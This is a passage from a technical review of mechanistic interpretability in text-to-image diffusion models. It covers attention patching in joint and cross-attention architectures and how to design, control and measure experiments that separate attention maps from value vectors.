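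The second method copies the donor's weights on the words but takes weight away from the image tokens. The third keeps the weights on the image tokens and changes only how the text's total weight is divided among the words. Copying the scores gives the text a total weight of 0.43, which neither run had. An experimenter has to report which method they used, because a change in the picture could come from the words or from weaker attention between image positions. The same problem arises when Shin and colleagues replace the image-to-image part, which they do before the softmax.

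### A common key shift no longer cancels

Adding the same vector to every text key has no effect in pure cross-attention, as shown earlier. In joint attention, the same shift changes how attention is divided between text and image tokens, because the image keys remain unchanged.

Let m be the total weight that an image token gives to text. If every text key moves by a vector δ and everything else stays fixed, Meral and colleagues show that the new total m′ satisfies

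m′ / (1 − m′) = m / (1 − m) · exp(q·δ / √d)

The weights of the words relative to one another don't change. But if ō_txt and ō_img are the weighted averages of the text values and the image values, the head output changes by

(m′ − m) · (ō_txt − ō_img)

For example, suppose m is 0.2, the text values average 5, and the image values average 1. The same shift raises all text scores by 1 at one position and lowers them by 1 at another, where the query points in the opposite direction.

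| | Before the shift | Text scores raised by 1 | Text scores lowered by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on text, joint attention | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Head output, joint attention | 1.8 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Head output, pure cross-attention | 5 | 5 | 5 |

One constant vector thus strengthens the text at one position and weakens it at another. In pure cross-attention, subtracting the average key change removes a part of the difference that has no effect, but here it would remove something that affects the image. A common shift b of the text values adds b to the output everywhere in pure cross-attention, but here it adds m·b, which varies with the weight m on text. As before, the result for keys holds exactly only if the shift comes after any key normalisation, which Stable Diffusion 3.5 uses.

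How well an image follows its prompt may depend partly on the total attention weight on text. Lv, Pan and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking Cross-Modal Interaction in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* that FLUX.1-dev has 4,096 image tokens and 512 text tokens at full resolution, so text would receive 11 per cent of the weight if all attention scores were equal. They multiply the image-to-text attention scores by a factor greater than 1 in the early steps. Compared with the unmodified models, results for spatial relationships improved by 16.4 per cent in FLUX.1-dev and 28.3 per cent in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

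These gains don't isolate the effect of attention, because Lv and colleagues also fine-tuned the models. Besides raising the total attention on text, multiplying the scores increases the contrast between words and lowers the weight of a word with a negative score relative to the image tokens. Adding a constant to all text scores would be a cleaner test, since it changes the total without changing the proportions between words.

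### Resetting the text keys and values

Meral and colleagues used key-value replacement to find out how reinforcement learning improves Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They studied one version trained to write requested text correctly, scored by text-recognition software (OCR), and another trained to raise PickScore, an automatic estimate of human preference. On the test prompts, training raised the OCR score by 0.344 and PickScore by 1.560.

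They also built a simpler version of each by adding fixed vectors, called steering vectors, to the original model's block outputs. The vectors are the same for every prompt, token and seed. These versions reproduced 94.4 per cent of the OCR gain and 90.8 per cent of the PickScore gain.

In the main test, image queries used the original model's text keys and values, computed on the same noisy latent. Everything else came from the improved model. If the improvement reached the image through the text, this replacement should remove it. In another test in the table, text queries used the original model's text keys and values.

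| Text keys and values reset for | OCR gain kept, steering vectors | OCR gain kept, trained model | PickScore gain kept, steering vectors | PickScore gain kept, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image queries | 20.5% | 26.4% | 10.5% | 24.5% |
| Text queries | 93.6% | 89.6% | 43.8% | 40.9% |

Resetting what text tokens receive from image tokens preserved at least 84.4 per cent of the gain in all four cases. The improvement in lettering therefore depends mainly on the text keys and values that image queries use. For PickScore, interactions among text tokens also matter. The losses from the two resets total more than 100 per cent, which makes sense if text tokens first change one another and then affect the image.

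Meral and colleagues also replaced the OCR-trained model's text keys and values with those of the original model plus the OCR steering vectors. The model then kept 95.2 per cent of its gain, compared with 44.0 per cent when they added the PickScore vectors instead. Because adding the OCR vectors restored the lost gain, it is unlikely that the first replacement had simply disrupted the model.

Meral and colleagues recovered 91.4 per cent of the OCR gain and 84.9 per cent of the PickScore gain with steering vectors fitted to the image features alone, so the text route isn't the only one that can produce such a gain. The replacement test used the same prompt in both runs, so it traces a difference between two models. An ordinary change of prompt could take a different route.

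It also doesn't separate keys from values, because the replacement covers both. The closest test is the earlier one on Wan2.1, a pure cross-attention model. Adding a constant to the whole text input of each cross-attention layer recovered 108.4 per cent of the gain, while adding one only to the input of the keys recovered none. This suggests that the gain comes through the values. But pure cross-attention cancels most of the effect of shifting all keys equally, so the test gives little evidence about keys that change differently from token to token. The result also doesn't carry over to joint attention, where even a common shift has an effect. Meral and colleagues ran no test with values alone.

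### Measuring what a token adds

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, looked for the blocks that matter for a given artist, celebrity or character. Testing every possible set of blocks would be slow, so they first ranked blocks by attention contribution. For text token j and image token i, this is

contributionᵢⱼ = ‖ Σₕ Mᵢⱼʰ · vⱼʰ · W_Oʰ ‖

where h runs over the heads. The measure multiplies each head's attention weight by the token's value vector and the output projection, adds up the heads, and takes the length of the result. It therefore combines routing with content. A token with a weight of 0.9 whose projected value has length 0.1 contributes 0.09 in a single head, while one with a weight of 0.05 and a length of 4 contributes 0.20. An attention map alone would rank them the other way round.

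The length measures only how much the token adds, not what it adds. Two tokens could contribute equal amounts while pushing the image features in opposite directions. A high score also doesn't show whether the weight or the value is responsible.

Zarei and colleagues' formula normalises attention weights over text tokens only, but they add that models such as FLUX use joint attention over text and image tokens instead. If one block gives text a total weight of 0.02 and another gives it 0.40, normalising over text alone hides a twentyfold difference between the blocks in how much text contributes to the image.

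For each block, Zarei and colleagues averaged the contribution of the relevant words over image tokens, prompts and seeds, then selected the blocks with the highest scores. To test the selection, they prompted the model with "the Batman walking through a desert" but gave the selected blocks the neutral prompt "a character walking through a desert". In PixArt-alpha, which has pure cross-attention, this only requires giving those blocks a different text input. In FLUX, they ran both prompts and overwrote the text features entering the selected blocks with those from the neutral prompt.

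Overwriting those features is a broader patch than the one Meral and colleagues used, because it changes the text queries as well as the keys and values. Each block also adds its result to the text features it received, so the neutral features reach later blocks unless the program restores the original ones after each selected block.

In FLUX, the intervention removed copyrighted characters, places and celebrities more effectively than animals, which suggests that more blocks contribute to generating animals. In PixArt-alpha, replacing the text in 4 of the 28 blocks made about 80 per cent of artists' styles undetectable by an automatic measure. Picasso's style typically required six to eight blocks and Van Gogh's about twelve.

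Zarei and colleagues also compared their ranking with a direct search over all windows of six neighbouring blocks in PixArt-alpha. The best window lowered a style-similarity score by 0.0812, from 0.8481 to 0.7669. The six blocks with the highest attention contribution lowered it by 0.0700, or 86 per cent as much, and finding them took about a twenty-eighth of the time. Attention contribution is therefore a useful but imperfect shortcut for choosing where to patch. PixArt-alpha uses pure cross-attention, so this comparison doesn't show how well the ranking works in FLUX.

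### Editing through image queries and keys

Prompt-to-Prompt copies the cross-attention map from the source run. In a joint-attention model, Shin and colleagues copy the image queries and keys instead of the image-to-text part of the attention map, which would be the direct equivalent. They do this in every block for the first 20 per cent of the steps. All values, and the text queries and keys, still come from the edited prompt.

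The image-to-image scores then match those of the source run, which preserves the source image's layout. The image-to-text scores combine the source's image queries with the edited prompt's text keys, so neither run would produce them without patching. In effect, the method is closer to copying self-attention, as Free-Prompt-Editing does in a U-Net, than to copying cross-attention.

One reason for this choice is that token positions can differ between prompts. T5 splits "panda" into three tokens but keeps "dragon" as one, so replacing one with the other shifts every later word. If the program copies the whole map without matching the tokens, it applies one word's weight to another word's value. Shin and colleagues conclude that the text-to-text part must stay unmodified. But the image-to-text part has the same mismatch and affects the image directly, so it may be the more important cause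 of the unwanted changes.

Speed is another reason to copy the image queries and keys instead of replacing part of the attention map. Replacing part of the map requires computing the map explicitly, which can take up to three times as long as standard optimised attention. Copying only the image-to-image part of the map gave nearly the same pictures as copying the image queries and keys, but was slower for this reason.

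They also copied different parts of the attention map from a run on "a photo-realistic bear dancing in the mountain" into a run with an empty prompt. Copying only the image-to-image part preserved the layout and shapes. The text-to-text part had the least effect, and copying the whole map gave the closest match to the bear. The maps recovered much of the picture even though the text values came from the empty prompt throughout. Hertz and colleagues saw a similar effect when a bicycle reappeared under their copied maps, but here the copied map also includes attention between image positions, and the evidence is a single set of pictures.

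In a broader test, Shin and colleagues edited images from 60 prompts and compared their method with two baselines. One baseline only kept the same seed, and the other switched to the new prompt after 20 per cent of the steps. A lower LPIPS means the edited image is closer to the source, and a higher CLIP score means it matches the new prompt better.

| Model | LPIPS, same seed | CLIP, same seed | LPIPS, prompt switch | CLIP, prompt switch | LPIPS, copied queries and keys | CLIP, copied queries and keys |
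|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 0.594 | 0.377 | 0.325 | 0.344 | 0.380 | 0.359 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.584 | 0.380 | 0.322 | 0.349 | 0.456 | 0.374 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.557 | 0.388 | 0.306 | 0.363 | 0.418 | 0.377 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.579 | 0.359 | 0.251 | 0.311 | 0.369 | 0.339 |

The method falls between the baselines on both measures in every model. It changes the picture more than a prompt switch does but matches the new prompt better. Human raters also judged it the best balance between preserving the source image and following the new prompt. Switching prompts later would bring that baseline even closer to the source, and switching earlier would give the new prompt more influence, so a fairer comparison would vary the switch point. The test didn't include copying only the image-to-text part, which is the closest equivalent of Prompt-to-Prompt,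 so it doesn't show how well that would work.

Shin and colleagues used PIE-Bench for their tests on photographs and included results for Prompt-to-Prompt in Stable Diffusion 1.4. In their own method, raising a threshold confines the edit to a smaller region of the image.

| Method | Structure distance (lower is better) | LPIPS, background (lower is better) | CLIP, edited region (higher is better) |
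|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-to-Prompt, DDIM inversion | 0.070 | 0.208 | 22.57 |
| Prompt-to-Prompt, direct inversion | 0.011 | 0.054 | 22.17 |
| FLUX.1-dev, inversion method alone | 0.026 | 0.144 | 21.59 |
| FLUX.1-dev, copied queries and keys, threshold 0.2 | 0.054 | 0.204 | 22.56 |
| FLUX.1-dev, copied queries and keys, threshold 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.126 | 21.61 |

The older editor with direct inversion preserved the photographs much better than either setting in FLUX. Shin and colleagues attribute this partly to the inversion method and partly to the benchmark, whose images suit the lower resolution of Stable Diffusion 1. Direct inversion alone cut Prompt-to-Prompt's structure distance from 0.070 to 0.011, a larger change than any difference between the FLUX settings.

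## How should a cross-attention patching experiment be designed and read?

The simplest way to test whether a word matters is to delete it from the prompt and generate the image again from the same seed. Maliha and Hougen (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Cross-Attention Interventions*, did this in Stable Diffusion, removing one word at a time. They recorded cross-attention throughout denoising and used it to map where each token contributes to the image. For each head, they also computed a "spike score" from the divergence between the distribution of its contributions across tokens before and after the deletion. They report that heads specialise and that the patterns vary over the denoising steps.

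If deleting a word from the prompt changes the image, we know the word mattered but not how it affected the image. Deleting "red" from "a red car" removes both its key and its value, and the softmax divides its attention weight among the remaining tokens. The vectors for "car" and the end tokens also change, because CLIP's causal mask lets each token attend to the ones before it. The queries change too after the first cross-attention layer.

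The spike score has a similar limitation. Suppose a head gives a share w of its total to the deleted word, and the other shares grow proportionally to replace it. If the score were the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one, it would be −log(1 − w). That is 0.05 for a head with w = 0.05 and 0.36 for one with w = 0.30, although the only change in either head is renormalisation. A head may also score highly because the picture changed and its queries changed with it. A high score is a good reason to patch a head, but it doesn't show that the head caused the change. *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts* tests its ranking of heads more directly, by weakening them in order of their estimated relevance to a concept.

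To separate the routes, an experimenter has to patch maps and values independently. No published study appears to have run all of the design proposed below. Yi and colleagues' end-token test comes closest, but it has no unpatched condition for the same prompt pairs and doesn't measure layout.

### Two pairs of prompts

One pair differs in an attribute and the other in layout:

| Pair | Prompt A | Prompt B |
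|---|---|---|
| Attribute | a red car on a road | a blue car on a road |
| Layout | a cat to the left of a dog | a cat to the right of a dog |

Only one word differs in each pair, and the tokens line up, so the experimenter can copy map columns without matching them first.

The layout pair needs screening because text-to-image models often fail to follow spatial relations in prompts (Rastegar, Chatalbasheva and colleagues, 2025). If both unpatched runs put the cat on the left, patching between them can't show what controls its position. The experimenter should generate the unpatched images first, keep only the seeds where both images match their prompts, and report how many seeds failed. The results then apply only to cases in which the model follows the prompt.

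In the layout pair, "cat" comes before "left" or "right", so its key and value are the same in both prompts. A value patch therefore can't change what "cat" itself contributes. Repeating the test with the animals in the opposite order would show whether this matters.

*PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining these methods to non-experts, notes that researchers normally run patches across many layers, positions and prompt pairs. The number of seeds also matters, because with 100 seeds a share near 50 per cent has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The interaction defined below combines four such shares, so its standard error could reach 10 points, or 5 with 400 seeds. Using the same seeds in every condition may reduce it. Testing whether a result holds for other colours or animals requires more prompt pairs, however many seeds are used.

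The experimenter also needs to choose layers and steps using prompts that are not in the final test. In each of their two benchmarks, Staniszewski and colleagues used 100 prompts for validation, including the search for layers, and kept 300 for testing.

### The four combinations

For each seed, the program runs prompts A and B without a patch and stores their attention maps and values. It then generates an image from the same noise for each combination of maps and values. The table shows four possible patterns of results, with invented percentages of images that have prompt B's property (a blue car, or a cat on the right).

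| Pattern | A's map, A's values | B's map, A's values | A's map, B's values | B's map, B's values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 | 90 | 10 | 95 |
| Content | 5 | 10 | 90 | 95 |
| Both necessary | 5 | 10 | 15 | 95 |
| Either sufficient | 5 | 90 | 90 | 95 |

Let Y be the percentage, with the source of the map as the first subscript and the source of the values as the second. The earlier three-term split then applies to finished images:

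routing = Y_BA − Y_AA

content = Y_AB − Y_AA

interaction = Y_BB − Y_BA − Y_AB + Y_AA

In the first row, routing accounts for 85 points, content for 5, and there is no interaction. In the third row, the interaction is 75 points, because patching the map or the values alone has little effect. In the last row, the interaction is −80 points, because the second patch adds almost nothing to the first.

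Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive the same interaction formula for language models, with the patched component as one factor and everything that bypasses it as the other. They prove that patching in opposite directions measures different quantities. The effect of the map is Y_BA − Y_AA with A as the recipient and Y_BB − Y_AB with B as the recipient, and the difference equals the interaction. In the last row of the table, these effects are 85 and 5 points, so someone who only patched A's maps into run B would conclude that maps hardly matter.

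The difference can be large. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 medium by their effect in each direction, the rank correlation was only 0.15 on one task. In GPT-2 small, it was 0.996 on another task, where the prompts differed only in whether one noun was singular or plural. They also prove an upper bound on the interaction that shrinks as the donor's activations get closer to the recipient's. The bound is a reason to use prompts that differ in one word, although one word can still change an image a great deal.

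If the patch covers every cross-attention layer and step, and text enters the network no other way, the maps and values determine the whole run, so the same four images cover patching in both directions. If the patch covers only some layers or steps, the rest of the network still uses either prompt A or prompt B, so each seed requires eight runs, including the two unpatched ones. Because changes accumulate over the steps, the result applies only to the chosen window.

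Percentages can also create an interaction because they are capped at 100. Two patches that each add 85 points can't add 170 together, so part of the −80 in the last row comes from this cap. A continuous measure, such as the horizontal distance between the cat and the dog, avoids this problem.

Two more runs help to explain a positive result. If patching in B's map moves the cat, the next run should patch B's keys alone, because the map depends on B's queries as well as its keys. If the cat then stays where it was, the original effect depended on B's queries, which are computed from its image. If patching in B's values has an effect with A's maps frozen, repeating the patch without freezing the maps shows how much larger the effect becomes when the values can also change later maps.

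### Controls

The first control uses the recipient run as its own donor. The patch writes back the numbers already there, so the image should not change. If it does, the code is probably copying from the wrong layer, step or head. Small rounding differences can arise if the patched run computes its attention maps explicitly and the unpatched run uses optimised attention, so both runs should use the same attention code.

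A donor from an unrelated prompt, such as "a bowl of soup on a table", tests whether a map or values from any other prompt would have the same effect. For the colour pair, a useful intermediate donor is "a blue vase on a table", which shares the colour but not the object. Studies of language models use similar controls. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) patches between correct and incorrect runs in both directions, then checks whether any correct-looking activation, or any change at all, would have the same effect. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses a donor prompt that follows the same rule but has different tokens, and patches an equal number of randomly chosen heads. It attributes an effect to the selected heads only if the real donor has a larger effect than both controls.

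Seeds that failed the screening are useful for testing layout. Suppose prompt A specifies a cat on the left, but one seed produces it on the right. The maps from that run have the donor's layout, even though the prompt didn't contain the word "right". If patching them in moves the cat as effectively as patching in prompt B's maps, the word isn't necessary for the effect.

An unrelated donor may change the layer's output by more or less than the real donor, so the experimenter should match the size of the change. If M″ is the unrelated donor's map, the control map is

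M̂ = M + α · (M″ − M)

with α between 0 and 1, chosen so that (M̂ − M)V is as large as (M′ − M)V. Each row of M̂ still sums to 1, and no weight is negative. If the match needs an α above 1, a different donor is necessary. The same formula works for values. It is also worth recording how much each main patch changes the output, because a value patch may have a stronger effect on the image simply by making a larger change.

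Classifier-free guidance needs its own controls. Its formula is equivalent to

ε̃ = (1 − s) · ε(zₜ, ∅) + s · ε(zₜ, C)

At a guidance scale s of 7.5, a patch that changes only the conditional prediction by D changes the guided prediction by 7.5·D. The same change to only the unconditional prediction changes the guided prediction by −6.5·D, pushing the image in the opposite direction. If both predictions change by D, the guided prediction also changes by only D. Many programs process both passes in one batch, so code that overwrites the whole batch patches both and can make a strong effect look weak. The main experiment should patch only the conditional pass, with separate runs for the unconditional pass and for both. Repeating the main experiment at s = 1 would show whether the result depends on guidance.

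### Maps and values that don't belong together

During training, keys and values always come from the same caption, and the queries come from a noisy version of the image it describes. Two of the four combinations break this link. Later layers then receive a mixture of B's map and A's values that may never have occurred in training, so their response may not show how the model normally works.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all normal activations lie within a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless if later computation ignores it, and "pernicious"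 if it activates pathways that the model doesn't normally use. A pernicious patch can still produce the expected answer. Someone who only wants a blue car may not care how the model produced it, but it matters if the claim is that the model normally makes cars blue in this way.

Checking that patched activations look normal may not be enough to show that a patch worked through the model's usual mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models. These pathways were inactive on ordinary prompts, but patches could activate them. Liu and Chen then tested whether two standard measures of distance from normal activations could identify which successful interventions had worked through a hidden pathway. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the measures scored 0.21 to 0.46 on one task and never exceeded 0.62 on either.

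A test on later layers did better. Liu and Chen restricted the units to their range in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when single units left their normal range, but only 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models when each unit stayed within its range and the combination was abnormal. A patch that mixes maps and values could easily produce such a combination. In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, however, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on units outside their normal range.

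An image version of this test could restrict later U-Net features to the range they have in ordinary pictures of blue cars. This version would be new, so its error rates would be unknown. In the meantime, raters can check the patched images for damage. If B's map with A's values gives a grey smear, the absence of a blue car is little evidence about colour. The control that takes maps from the recipient's own prompt with another seed also helps, because its map and values come from the same prompt and only the image features don't match.

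### Measuring the images

No single score covers both pairs, because each measure misses something:

| Measure | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | overall match between an image and a text | where objects are, which object has which colour, anything the text doesn't mention |
| Text recognition | letters in the image | the rest of the scene |
| Object detector | which objects are present and where | colour and style, and objects that the patch has distorted |
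| Question-answering model | specific attributes and relations | details that it guesses from context |
| SSIM or LPIPS | distance from a reference image | whether layout or appearance changed, and whether the change was the intended one |
| Human rating | whatever the raters judge | anything the question leaves out |

A CLIP score can mislead when the prompt doesn't mention the change an intervention is meant to make. In *DreamReader*, Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) trained an intervention to add spectacles to images from SDXL-Turbo and applied it in different parts of the U-Net. For "A photo of Jack Sparrow", they judged the upsampling blocks most effective, but that image had a CLIP score of only 0.246, compared with 0.321 without the intervention and 0.325 and 0.327 for the other two versions. Adding spectacles could not improve the match to this prompt, so a researcher who picked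 the highest score would have rejected the best result. The paper's FID and LPIPS scores also need care, because for the downsampling blocks each is identical to the last digit for Jack Sparrow and Simba. The scores presumably describe a whole run rather than the single images beside them.

Text-recognition results depend on how mistakes are scored. The OCR score defined by Staniszewski and colleagues ignores letter order, so "POTS" on a stop sign would score 1. They also report Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one word into another, which is 4 for "POTS" and "STOP". They keep these text measures separate from those that compare the whole image with the original.

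Layout and appearance need the same separation, and both measures should be applied to both pairs:

- For layout, a segmentation model outlines each object, and the program records the outline's centre and area. In the animal pair, the main result is the cat's horizontal position minus the dog's, divided by the image width.
- For appearance, the program averages the colour inside the outline, or gives a classifier the object with its surroundings blanked out.

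The program has to find the car's outline again in every patched image. If it reused the recipient's outline and the car had moved, it would measure the colour of the road.

If B's map makes the car smaller and moves it, but the car stays red, the map has changed layout but not colour. If the car also turns blue while the values still come from "red", the map carries more than location. In the animal example, seeing the cat move to the right and keep its original fur would be equally informative.

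Some words don't have an outline to measure, so Tang and colleagues had people rate their maps for all parts of speech. The average scores ranged from 3.4 to 4.2, which they describe as fair to good. In the patching experiment, raters should see the images in random order without knowing the condition, and answer separate questions about position, colour and image quality.

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), a study of vision-language models, compares prompt pairs by reporting the fraction of the donor's effect that a patch recovers and the share of cases in which the top answer flips. The share of flips is a useful second measure because the fraction becomes unstable when the donor and recipient hardly differ. In the animal example, the share of flips is the percentage of seeds in which the cat changes sides.

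### What current tools can patch

Prakash and colleagues built DreamReader as a general toolkit for experimenting on text-to-image models. Users can choose the module, layer, head and denoising step at which to intervene, and can scale activations, set them to zero, corrupt them or add a learned direction. The toolkit also supports causal patching and records each run's seeds, prompts and settings. It has no separate named operations for patching keys, values and maps. Its hooks should reach keys and values if the model computes them in their own modules, but probably not maps, which usually exist only inside the attention function. Support for FLUX-style models is planned but not yet available.

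*Patch Explorer*, by Grabe, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, presents an interactive tool for changing the outputs of single cross-attention heads. (The "patches" in its name are small regions of the image.) The user selects heads, image regions and steps, then either scales the output or replaces it with the output for another prompt. Two heads in layer 9 affected a unicorn's horn. Setting their output to zero removed the horn, and amplifying it also enlarged the horns of other animals. Using the text "unicorn" in the relevant regions added a horn to a Pegasus. Each intervention replaces or scales the joint result of keys and values, so these experiments can't show whether the horn depends on routing or content.

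NNsight, on which Grabe and colleagues built their interface, is the better starting point for the four-combination design. It lets users change a model's internal activations with ordinary PyTorch code (*NNsight and NDIF*, 2024), so a researcher can write the separate patches. The original Prompt-to-Prompt code already has a suitable place for the map patch. In an excerpt in the slides *prompt to prompt*, a controller receives each map after the softmax and can return a different one before the layer computes its output.

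A modified version, *efficient prompt to prompt*, gives the attention layer one text embedding for keys and another for values, which requires changing two lines of the underlying library. It doesn't need to store attention weights, so it can use memory-efficient attention. But it combines the donor's keys with the recipient's queries, so it is a key patch and can't replace the map patches in the four combinations.
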